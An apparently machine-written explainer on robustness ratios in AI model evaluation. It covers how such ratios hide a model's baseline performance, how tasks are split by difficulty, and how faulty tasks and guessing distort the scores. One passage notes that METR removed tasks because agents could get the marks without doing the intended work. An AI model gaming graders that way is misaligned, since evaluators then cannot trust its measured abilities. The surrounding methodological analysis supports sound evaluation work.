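# Ratio-based robustness scores for AI models: what they hide and how to report performance across task subsets

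## What a robustness ratio is and why evaluators use it

A robustness ratio is an AI model's success rate on harder tasks as a percentage of its success rate on easier ones. Evaluators run the model on two groups of tasks, one of which is more difficult or has been deliberately altered, and divide the success rate on that group by the rate on the other. A model that correctly answers 80% of a set of questions, and 60% when the same questions contain typing errors, has a robustness ratio of 75%. Researchers report the measure, under several names, for language models (the systems behind chatbots) and for agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out work over many steps.

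Evaluators use a robustness ratio because it gives them a single number that seems to describe how sturdy a model is, separately from how good it is. But the ratio hides the model's level of performance. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 8% to 6% both give a ratio of 75%. Anyone computing or judging such a score needs to know what the denominator was and how many tasks the score is based on.

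### The basic terms

A task is one problem with a way of grading the result, such as a chemistry question or a bug to fix. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same task can end differently. Some evaluators make ten runs per task, while others make one. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed.

Two invented models, A and B, each attempt 20 easier tasks and 20 harder tasks once. Model A solves 18 of the easier tasks, a success rate of 90%, and 9 of the harder ones, or 45%. Its success rate is 45 percentage points lower on the harder tasks, which is a relative drop of 50% because 45 is half of 90. Papers on robustness often use a per cent sign for both figures, so the reader has to work out which is meant.

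Some analyses replace the success rate with its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. Model A's log-odds on the easier tasks are ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. Unlike a success rate, log-odds have no minimum or maximum.

Twenty tasks is a small sample, and another twenty of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different success rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For 18 successes in 20, the Wilson method, a common formula for success rates, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%.

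Model B is much the weaker of the two. It solves 8 of the easier tasks and 6 of the harder ones.

| | Easier subset | Harder subset | Percentage-point difference | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | −45 | 50% |
| Model B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | −10 | 75% |

### One quantity under several names

Write p_easy for the success rate on the easier subset, also known as baseline performance, and p_hard for the rate on the harder subset. The robustness ratio is then

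R = p_hard / p_easy

which gives 0.45/0.90 = 0.50 for Model A and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for Model B. Model B has the higher ratio although Model A solves more tasks in both subsets, ten more of the easier and three more of the harder. Model A even does better on the harder tasks than Model B does on the easier ones. There is no mistake in the arithmetic: B keeps a larger share of a smaller amount.

"Retention" and "relative robustness" are other names for R. Many papers print the relative drop instead, which is the part lost:

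(p_easy − p_hard) / p_easy = 1 − R

The relative drop goes by several names. *PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark of adversarial prompts, introduced it to language-model testing as the Performance Drop Rate. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) keeps that name and writes the formula as one minus the ratio of the disturbed score to the clean score, or 1 − R. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) calls the same fraction the Robustness Degradation Index. Readers can convert between retention and relative drop, provided they notice which one is reported, since a high retention is good and a high drop is bad. R can exceed 100% if a model does better on the disturbed tasks, in which case its relative drop is negative.

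One variant measures a different quantity. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test still gets some answers right, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, subtract the chance score from both rates before dividing. In one of their tests, a model must decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets a third right on average. RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained for the task, gets 87.8% right and keeps 72% of its above-chance performance when they delete every noun. The plain ratio for the same result would be about 83%.

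### Paired and unpaired designs

Evaluators can obtain the harder subset in two ways. In a paired design, they run the same tasks in an original and an altered form. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) took 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks and made twelve altered versions of every task by removing information the agent needed, adding irrelevant material, or adding errors such as a false description of a software tool. In an unpaired design, the two subsets contain different tasks. *MSCoRe* (Lei, Xie and colleagues, 2025), for example, divides a model's score on hard questions by its score on easy ones.

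The formula is the same with or without paired tasks, but pairing changes how to interpret the result. With pairs, the topic and grading stay fixed, so a fall in the success rate reflects the alteration plus chance variation between runs. Without pairs, the harder tasks may also be longer, cover other subjects, or be graded more strictly, and the ratio includes the effects of those differences too.

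Pairs also let an evaluator track individual tasks, which gives "retention" another meaning. Suppose Model B's 20 harder tasks are altered versions of the 20 easier ones. Of the eight tasks it solved before, it might still solve six and fail two, with no new successes. Or it might fail four of the eight and solve two that it had failed before. R is 75% in both cases. *StabilityBench* (2026), which tests whether a misleading conversation can make a model abandon a correct answer, counts only the tasks that the model solved in their original form and reports the share it then gets wrong. By that measure, Model B's loss is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second.

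A ratio can hide many changed answers when gains and losses cancel out. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the model and kept the tasks the same. Researchers trained a small model further on medical questions and compared its answers on four other tests before and after. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, so a ratio of the two success rates would have been almost 100%.

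### Accuracy retention in PHRBench

*PHRBENCH* (2026), a recent benchmark that uses the ratio in a fairly typical way, tests what language models do when the material they are working from contains a false statement. Its 460 questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write one true statement and either ten false ones (for science questions) or three (for programming problems), then checked the statements by hand and with a further model. One chemistry question asks which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point. The true version adds that branching in such molecules generally weakens the attraction between them, and the false version says that branching strengthens it.

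Eighteen models answered every version of each question ten times. Accuracy retention is the accuracy when a question comes with a false statement, divided by the accuracy when it comes with a true one, times 100. Comparing with a true statement rather than with the bare question keeps the effect of falsehood separate from the effect of having an extra sentence to read.

Accuracy fell for all eighteen models, by 7.7 percentage points on average (the main text prints this as "7.7%"). Dividing the published accuracies for five of them gives these ratios:

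| Model | With a true statement | With a false statement | Fall in percentage points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 84.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.3% | 22.4% | 9.9 | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2% | 29.5% | 1.7 | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 83.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.2-3B show the same pattern as Models A and B. The small Llama model keeps nearly all of its accuracy, while GPT-5.2 loses more than a quarter of its own but still answers far more questions correctly than Llama does under the best conditions.

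The main claim of *PHRBENCH* is that larger models are more vulnerable to false context. In support, it points out that the fall doubles from 4.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 8.0 points for the 72-billion one. Retention hardly differs between these two models and is, if anything, slightly higher for the larger one, so for Qwen2.5 the claim depends on whether one subtracts or divides. For Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, the claim holds on either measure. Retention drops from about 95% to 81% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, and from 93% to 85% between the two Llama-3.1 models.

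The same choice affects comparisons between subjects. Accuracy fell least in chemistry, by an average of 6.57 points, and most in biomedicine, by 8.34 points. But the models initially averaged only 23.0% in chemistry, against 57.2% in biomedicine, so they lost over a quarter of their correct answers in chemistry and about a seventh in biomedicine. *PHRBENCH* cautions against reading the small fall in chemistry as robustness, because the models had much less accuracy to lose there.

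### The case for dividing

*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) argues for the ratio using two imaginary models. One falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 60% to 55%. Subtraction treats the drops as equal, at five percentage points each (the paper writes "5%"). But the second model had fewer correct answers to start with, so each one it loses is a larger share of its original total. Its relative drop is 8.33%, compared with 6.25% for the first model.

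The paper then used the relative drop to compare a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on nine multiple-choice tests. Each question included a hint that named a wrong option as the correct one. In every family, the larger model had the smaller relative drop. The smaller models also tended to lose more percentage points, so the conclusion did not depend on the choice of measure.

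The argument is reasonable, but it depends on counting correct answers. Someone who has to fix a model's errors might count those instead. The first model now looks worse, because its errors rise by a quarter, from 20 in a hundred to 25, while the second model's rise by an eighth, from 40 to 45.

Xu and colleagues give a reason for using a ratio that does not depend on intuitions about what a lost answer is worth. Models with low clean scores cannot fall far, so they will look robust in percentage points "simply because they have less to lose". Model B could lose at most 40 points, while Model A could lose 90.

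They also use the ratio to compare two benchmarks whose scores are on different scales. APEX-Agents gives partial credit for professional work such as financial analysis, while Toolathlon grades each task as passed or failed. The average score of their ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. In relative terms, Toolathlon scores fell further, by 26.4% against 21.8%. Division cancels the units, but it can't show whether losing a quarter of a model's partial credit is comparable to failing a quarter of the tasks it used to pass.

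The ratio's main promise is that it separates robustness from capability. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), which tests models on questions about degraded images, recommends the relative drop because it "decouples the base performance" from the evaluation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes similar ratios in a set of metrics it describes as independent of raw accuracy. If that is right, evaluators can compare the robustness of a weak model and a strong one directly. Xu and colleagues make this kind of comparison and name Kimi-K3 the most robust model on APEX-Agents. Its score fell from 40.0 to 39.0, a ratio of 97.5%. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, a ratio of 94.3%, but still scored about twice as high as Kimi-K3 on the disturbed tasks.

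When two models have the same baseline score, the choice of robustness measure doesn't affect which one ranks higher. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the undisturbed APEX-Agents tasks, then 54.1 and 36.4 on the disturbed ones, so Hunyuan ranks higher whether one subtracts the scores, divides them or compares only the disturbed scores. The choice can affect the ranking when baselines differ, and evaluators adopted the ratio to handle those differences.

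## How tasks are sorted into easier and harder subsets

The meaning of a robustness ratio depends on what makes the harder tasks harder. Suppose Model A scores 90% on easier tasks and 45% on harder ones, a ratio of 50%. If the easier tasks are short bug fixes and the harder ones are long programming projects, the drop shows limited ability, because there are many projects the model cannot complete. If the harder tasks are the same bug fixes with reworded instructions, the drop shows fragility, because the model could do the work and failed when only the wording changed.

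Evaluators can sort tasks by expert judgement, how long people take to complete them, how "messy" the work is, or whether earlier models failed them. They can also alter existing tasks.

### Expert labels and human completion time

The method that takes the least work is to have the task writers label each task's difficulty. GAIA, a test for general-purpose AI assistants, has three difficulty levels. As Rabanser and colleagues describe them, Level 1 tasks need a simple lookup, Level 2 tasks need several steps of reasoning, and Level 3 tasks need coordination of several tools.

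Labels like these rarely separate difficulty from other things that change with it. For example, a Level 3 task gives an agent more chances to misuse a tool. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. MSCoRe also compares hard questions with easy ones, and answer length affects the score.

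Timing people is a less subjective way to measure a task's difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this for a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals and averages the successful ones for each task. It relies on estimates for 21 tasks. The paper uses these times mainly to calculate each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but they can also divide tasks into shorter and longer ones.

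The time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for models. The models' average success rate fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time, and human time explained 83% of the variation between tasks. Much of that 83% depended on including tasks that take only seconds. A reader of *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, repeated the calculation without those tasks and found that human time explained about half of the variation.

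The measure also depends on who is timed. METR gave contractors some issues from its own codebase, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One issue involved adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes, while the AI models failed all of about 30 runs. If the boundary between easier and harder tasks is one hour, this task is easier by the maintainer's time but harder by the contractor's.

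Longer tasks may also cover different subjects from shorter ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, solved about 60% of METR's tasks in the one-to-two-hour range and none in the two-to-four-hour range. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the second group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The essay's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity because it could be misused. If so, the model's ratio of zero between these two groups reflects subject more than length. METR has since enlarged its collection to about 230 tasks, but according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the types of task that happen to be common at a given length still have "a lot of influence".

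### Altered versions of the same tasks

Altering the same tasks, as in a paired design, avoids this problem. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. On GAIA, the robustness ratios for these three kinds of change had no systematic relationship with the three difficulty levels. This is a good reason not to treat a model's drop in performance on reworded tasks as a substitute for its drop on harder ones, or the reverse.

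A drop in performance shows fragility only if the alteration leaves the required work unchanged, as a faithful paraphrase does. Removing information that the agent needs, as Xu and colleagues did in some versions of their tasks, makes the work harder, so the drop may also reflect limited ability.

The evaluator also has to establish that the model could do the original task, and one success is weak evidence of that. A model with a 50% chance of passing each version will pass the original and fail the paraphrase one time in four, even though the wording doesn't affect its success rate.

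Sometimes an alteration has the opposite of its intended effect. In one METR task, the agent searched a folder of documents for a fact in "the AR report". To make the task messier, researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the folder. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%, a robustness ratio of 147%.

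The original wording had misled o1, which often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. Rabanser and colleagues would have recorded this ratio as 1 because they clamp their ratios, replacing any value above 1 with 1. This keeps their scores between 0 and 1 but hides cases where the supposedly harder version was easier.

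### METR's messiness split

Real work tends to be less orderly than a test, with incomplete instructions, changing circumstances, and some mistakes that can't be undone. Kwa and colleagues (2025) examined whether such features made tasks harder for AI agents than their length alone would suggest.

A researcher and two contractors checked each task for 16 "messiness" factors. They asked, for example, whether the task came from real life, whether it required careful use of a limited resource, whether the environment changed on its own, and whether the agent lacked a way to check its answer. Each factor present added one point, giving a score from 0 to 16.

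METR left out the 66 shortest tasks, which have a single step, so about 104 remained. The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. It then compared models on the messier and less messy halves, of roughly 50 tasks each.

Models did worse on the messier half. Each extra point of messiness reduced success by "roughly 8.1%" compared with the success predicted from the task's length. This figure may or may not be in percentage points, because the paper defines the underlying measure both as observed minus predicted success and as that difference divided by predicted success. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in this measure.

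The models improved at similar speeds on both halves. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points on each half between January 2023 and May 2025. METR saw no sign of a plateau on messier tasks. Since success on those tasks started lower, the equal gain in points raised the ratio of their success rate to that of the less messy half.

The writer Nathan Witkin drew a much less favourable conclusion in *Against the METR graph*. No model in METR's chart exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin considers the most realistic. He argues that this figure should have been METR's main result.

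Witkin has a point about realism, as even METR's messier tasks were tidier than ordinary work. But the 30% figure does not isolate the effect of messiness. The messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. If success on the short, messy tasks rose by 40 points, the best models must have reached at least 40% on them, so length probably explains part of the low overall figure. METR also picked messiness factors that it expected to be hard for the models of the time. Kwa and colleagues call the list "at least somewhat adversarially selected" and warn that it may exaggerate the effect of messiness.

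Separating the effects of messiness and length would require comparing messy and tidy tasks of similar length, and METR had few tasks for that. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, said the team had done only the work needed to establish the main trend, which left the data "insufficient to do some secondary and subset analyses". That caution applies to analyses like the messiness split, though Kwa did not name it.

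### Tasks that earlier models failed

Many hard tests consist of questions that existing models got wrong. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators filtered the questions against the best language models available. METR's approach is milder but still leaves room for selection bias, because by Kwa's account it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years.

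Labeling tasks as hard because a model failed them can mislead, since some failures are bad luck. Suppose a model has a true 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, so no task is harder for it than any other. An evaluator runs the model once, it solves 50, and the evaluator labels those 50 easy and the other 50 hard. On this run, the model solved all of the "easy" tasks and none of the "hard" ones, so the ratio of hard-task to easy-task accuracy is 0. On a rerun, it solves about 25 from each group, and the ratio is about 1.

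When tasks do differ in difficulty, the error is smaller but doesn't disappear. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 50, so the true ratio is 0.11. Sorting by a single run will put about five tasks of each kind in the wrong group. On that run, the ratio is still 0. On a rerun, the model solves about 18% of the tasks labelled hard and 82% of those labelled easy, so the ratio is about 0.22, twice the true figure.

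This kind of selection also distorts comparisons between models. If a second model also has a 50% chance of solving each of the 100 equally hard tasks, and its failures are unrelated to the first model's, it will solve about half of each group and get a ratio of about 1. The first model's ratio is 0, even though it had the same chance of solving each task. A model whose failures helped define the hard subset is therefore at a disadvantage unless the evaluator runs it again.

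Using several runs to choose the tasks reduces the problem. A task with a 50% chance of success has only a 1 in 32 chance of producing five failures in a row, so about three of the 100 would end up in the hard subset by luck. The evaluator should then calculate the ratio from new runs.

Another option is to select tasks that several models failed. *Taxi* (2026) describes an experiment in which four AI agents each reviewed 2,737 warnings from automated code scanners and decided whether they pointed to real flaws. All four were wrong about the same 574 warnings. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been about 120, so coincidence does not explain most of the shared failures.

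A single code repository accounted for 265 of the 574 warnings that all four agents got wrong. An evaluator who used these shared failures as a hard subset would largely be testing how well models handle one project. Without that repository, 309 shared failures remain, still nearly five times as many as independent errors would produce.

### Faulty tasks

Models may also fail the same task because the task itself is faulty. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer-service worker, talking to a simulated passenger and changing bookings according to a written policy. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the tasks and found contradictory booking rules and vague instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used the audit to clean up their own evaluation. They counted 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty and kept the other 26. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the results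 page for the reduced set, some of the discarded tasks request actions that are impossible because they involve dates in the past.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. A user asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two that remain cost $402 and $306. The agent makes all the right changes and correctly reports $708, but fails because the answer key requires the number 1628, a total that includes the cancelled flights.

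Faults like this lower the maximum score an agent can reach. If the 24 faulty airline tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 26 out of 50, or 52%. If those 50 tasks were the harder subset and the agent scored 100% on the easier one, its robustness ratio would be 0.52. The real maximum on the airline tasks is probably higher, because an agent can pass a vague task by happening to interpret it as the answer key does. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that maximum at roughly 70%.

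Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks before learning of the earlier work and judged 25 of them faulty. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the agents' average estimated chance of succeeding on a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. For both averages to be correct, the average on the removed tasks must have been only about 1.6%.

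Faulty tasks affect a ratio differently depending on which subset contains them. Suppose 4 of the 20 harder tasks given to Models A and B are impossible, while all the easier ones are sound. Removing the four raises Model A's harder-subset score from 9 out of 20 to 9 out of 16, and its ratio from 50% to 62.5%. Model B's ratio rises from 75% to about 94%. Both ratios increase by a quarter, so the ranking stays the same, but Model B now appears to lose almost nothing on harder tasks.

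In a paired design, an impossible task is usually impossible in both versions. It then lowers both success rates by the same proportion, so the effect cancels out when one rate is divided by the other. This fits the results of Rabanser and colleagues, who found that switching from the full τ-bench airline set to the clean one improved accuracy for all agents but did not reliably improve robustness.

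Other faults make scores too high. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its task collection, changed or removed some tasks because agents could easily get the marks without doing the intended work. Models may also have seen public answers in training. Witkin identified 35 of the groups of related tasks in METR's original collection and found public solutions for 11. Inflated scores make a model look less robust if they are on the easier subset and more robust if they are on the harder one.

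### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions create a floor for scores, since random guessing among four options gets about 25% right. If Model C falls from 100% on an easier set of such questions to 60% on a harder set, and Model D falls from 40% to 30%, their ratios are 0.60 and 0.75, so D seems more robust.

But much of D's score is guesswork. Assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected success rate is

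p = k + (1 − k)/4

and rearranging gives

k = (p − 0.25)/0.75

Model D answers a fifth of the easier questions correctly without guessing (k = 0.20) and guesses another fifth correctly. On the harder questions, k is below 0.07.

| | Success rate, easier | Success rate, harder | Plain ratio | Known, easier | Known, harder | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 100% | 46.7% | 0.47 |
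| Model D | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 20% | 6.7% | 0.33 |

The correction reverses the ranking. Model C keeps nearly half of its corrected score and Model D keeps a third. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use the same correction.

The formula assumes that models guess at random, but they often don't. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the formula will overstate what it knows. A convincing wrong option can push the success rate below 25%, which makes the corrected score negative. The corrected ratio is also unstable for weak models because its denominator is small. If Model D scored 35% instead of 40% on the easier questions, its corrected ratio would jump from 0.33 to 0.50.

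Most agent tasks need no correction for guessing, since an agent can't repair a program by picking from a list. Guessing is a bigger risk when a benchmark mixes formats. Some of METR's shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of a correct guess, whereas its longer tasks generally require the agent to produce something. In a ratio of long-task to short-task success, lucky guesses would raise only the denominator, making weak models look less robust than they are. Kwa and colleagues found that guessing affected the time horizons of only GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models in the study.

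### Splits chosen after seeing the results

An evaluator who has already seen the scores can get almost any ratio by choosing where to split the tasks. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves about a third of the 14 METR tasks in the harder group if "harder" means one to four hours, but none if it means two to four hours.

Trying many properties and reporting the most striking one has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and 16 unrelated properties, none of which affects its performance, each split the tasks in half. More than half the time, at least one property will show a gap of 20 percentage points or more by chance alone. Success rates of 60% and 40%, for example, give a ratio of 0.67, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a weakness in the model.

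METR avoided this mistake by adding all 16 messiness factors into a single score. But its analysis was not a fully independent test, because the researchers had first noticed that agents struggled with messy tasks, then defined messiness and measured its effect on the same collection of tasks. They expected the score to work less well for models released long before or after the study.

Removing faulty tasks from a test after seeing the results can also introduce bias. Kirgis and colleagues began their search for faulty tasks with those that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and they told their AI judges to stop if a run had passed. This procedure can find correct work that was marked as failing, but it can't find incorrect work that was marked as passing, so removing the flagged tasks is likely to raise scores. The researchers did check the tasks by hand, and the agreement with the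 earlier audit suggests that most of the faults were real.

The safest approach is to fix the sorting rule and the boundary before running the models. If an interesting split appears only afterwards, the evaluator can test it on new tasks. Rerunning the models on the old tasks can show whether the split was due to luck in the first run, but not whether it depends on peculiarities of those tasks.

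## How the ratio depends on a model's baseline performance

A robustness ratio hides how high the two success rates were. This matters because a model's baseline performance affects its ratio, so the ratio doesn't measure robustness separately from capability. Very weak models can get high ratios because their success rates have little room to fall. Strong models can get them too, because the same increase in difficulty removes a smaller share of their successes.

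### Weak models with high ratios

Lei and colleagues built MSCoRe to test how well language models reason about industrial processes with several stages. Easy questions concern one stage, such as choosing a lightweight material for a car part, while hard questions ask for a plan that covers many stages, from design to recycling. Each answer gets a ROUGE-L score from 0 to 100, which measures how closely its wording and word order match a reference answer.

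These are the results on automotive questions for five of the fifteen models:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.78 | 45.42 | 0.93 |
| Phi4-14B | 44.48 | 17.97 | 0.40 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.18 | 37.74 | 1.10 |
| Bloomz-3B | 18.55 | 19.66 | 1.06 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 6.34 | 9.19 | 1.45 |

GPT-4o scores highest of the fifteen models on both the easy and the hard questions but ranks seventh by ratio. Llama3.2-3B ranks first by ratio, although it scores lowest on both kinds of question and its score on the hard ones is about a fifth of GPT-4o's.

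Lei and colleagues suggest that wordiness may explain ratios above 1. Hard questions often call for longer answers, so a wordy model may match more of the reference text simply by writing more, "even if the underlying logic is not perfectly sound". They give GLM4-9B and Yi-1.5-6B as examples. The explanation may also apply to Bloomz-3B and Llama3.2-3B, which they do not name. Comparing answer lengths would help test this.

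Bloomz-3B's scores suggest a related cause. On automotive and pharmaceutical questions, its average scores at all three difficulty levels are between 16.7 and 19.7. A model would produce this pattern if it answered every question with much the same general remarks about manufacturing, because some of its words would match almost any reference answer. The scores alone cannot show that Bloomz-3B did this. If it did, the matching words would set a minimum for both scores, as lucky guesses do on a multiple-choice test, and push the ratio towards 1.

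A small denominator also makes the ratio unstable. Llama3.2-3B's ratio is 1.45 on automotive questions, 0.88 on electronics and 0.48 on pharmaceuticals, so it ranks as the most robust of the fifteen models on automotive questions and the least robust on pharmaceuticals. Yet its easy and hard scores never differ by more than five points. GPT-4o loses almost nine points on electronics, but its ratio stays between 0.82 and 0.93 in all three industries.

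The ratio can fall even when a model improves on both easy and hard questions. In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt. Bloomz-3B's score rose from 19.72 to 25.84 on easy questions and from 19.34 to 20.53 on hard ones, but its ratio dropped from 0.98 to 0.79. A ranking by ratio would therefore put the version without the example first, even though a user would want the one with it.

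### Equal losses and unequal ratios

Among models well above the floor, however, a higher baseline tends to raise the ratio. Suppose two models each lose 2 units of log-odds on harder tasks. One falls from 88% to 50%, a ratio of 0.57, and the other falls from 50% to 12%, a ratio of 0.24. The stronger model's ratio is more than twice as high, even though the harder tasks affected both models equally on the log-odds scale.

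This follows from the arithmetic of odds. Losing d units of log-odds divides a model's odds of success by e^d. If the model starts from a baseline success rate p, its robustness ratio is

R = 1 / (p + (1 − p)e^d)

For a loss of 2 units, e^d is about 7.4, so the denominator is an average of 1 and 7.4 with weights p and 1 − p. The ratio approaches 1 as the baseline approaches 100%, and 1/7.4, or about 0.14, as the baseline approaches zero.

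| Baseline | Success rate after losing 2 units of log-odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 12% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 24% | 0.34 |
| 88% | 50% | 0.57 |
| 98% | 87% | 0.89 |

Whether log-odds are the right scale for robustness is a separate question, since ratios, differences and odds can rank the same models differently. But real models have behaved much like the ones in this table. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new test photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but the new photographs turned out to be slightly harder. All the models they tested, which spanned about a decade of research, did worse on the new set. The last two columns here are calculated from their published accuracies:

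| Model | Original photographs | New photographs | Ratio | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The loss in log-odds hardly changes across the models and is slightly larger for the best one, although the steady rise in the ratio from 0.69 to 0.87 looks like a decade of progress in robustness. A constant log-odds loss of 0.55 would by itself raise the ratio from 0.68 at the lowest of these baselines to 0.89 at the highest.

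Recht and colleagues drew the more optimistic conclusion. They fitted straight lines to the accuracies themselves, without converting them to log-odds. For ImageNet, the line was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that they also rebuilt, the slope was 1.69 and the constant was −72.7. Because both slopes are above 1, each percentage point that a model gained on the old photographs was worth more than a point on the new ones. They took this to mean that robustness improves with accuracy.

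The ratio is the same at every baseline only if the line's constant is zero, so that the line passes through the origin. The ImageNet line has a negative constant, and dividing its equation by the original accuracy gives a ratio of 1.11 − 20.2/(original accuracy), which rises with accuracy. If the constant is positive, as it tends to be when a test has a floor, weaker models get higher ratios.

The same reasoning applies to Models A and B. Model A fell from 90% to 45%, a loss of 2.4 units of log-odds, while Model B fell from 40% to 30%, a loss of 0.44. If Model A had lost only 0.44 units, it would have scored 85% on the harder tasks and had a ratio of 0.95. If Model B had lost 2.4 units, it would have scored 6% and had a ratio of 0.14. On this scale, Model B's lower baseline reduced its ratio, but its ratio was still higher than Model A's because its loss was much smaller.

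### The claim that the ratio is independent of performance

Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Onion* that the robustness ratio "is independent of absolute performance" and can therefore be used to compare different models and datasets. It was their main measure when they tested object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, on blurred, distorted or pixelated images.

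In the same paragraph, they report that the ratio rises roughly linearly with accuracy. They later use this relationship to explain earlier findings. For example, they suggest that Grounding DINO was a more robust detector than OWL-ViT because it was more accurate on clean images. This relationship is compatible with the claim of independence only if "independent" means that the units cancel out. Units cancel out in any ratio, and this does not make models with different baselines comparable.

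In their results for GLIP, a family of detectors, the ratio tended to be higher for versions with higher clean scores. With pixelated images, the ratio was 0.47 for the version with the lowest clean score (42.9 out of 100) and 0.67 for the version with the highest (51.2). The other three versions fell in between on both measures.

A correlation like this does not prove that the ratio is biased, because better detectors may really be less sensitive to poor images. Pathak and colleagues trace most of the differences in robustness to the part of the detector that first processes the image, and GLIP's best version has a larger one than the others. Improving this part could raise both the clean score and the share of it that remains after pixelation. Readers cannot separate this from the arithmetic effect using the ratio alone, since both make the ratio rise with the baseline.

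One exception is a version of GLEE, another detector. Further training raised its score from 44.0 to 60.4 on clean images and from 36.2 to 41.9 on pixelated ones, but its ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.69. Like Bloomz-3B, it looked less robust even though it had improved on both tests.

The trend reverses for models with very low baseline scores. The detector FIBER-B scored 49.5 on clean images and 30.8 on pixelated ones, a ratio of 0.62. A version further trained to find the object that a phrase refers to was much worse at ordinary detection, scoring 15.5 and 10.9, yet its ratio was higher, at 0.70. Pathak and colleagues call such ratios "abnormally high" and explain that random predictions remain random when the image gets worse. In another comparison, they left out five of thirteen datasets because accuracy was close to zero. This precaution is sensible because the ratio depends on baseline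 performance.

### Robustness as a by-product of accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that once a model has mastered a task, it also becomes robust to changes in wording. They conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

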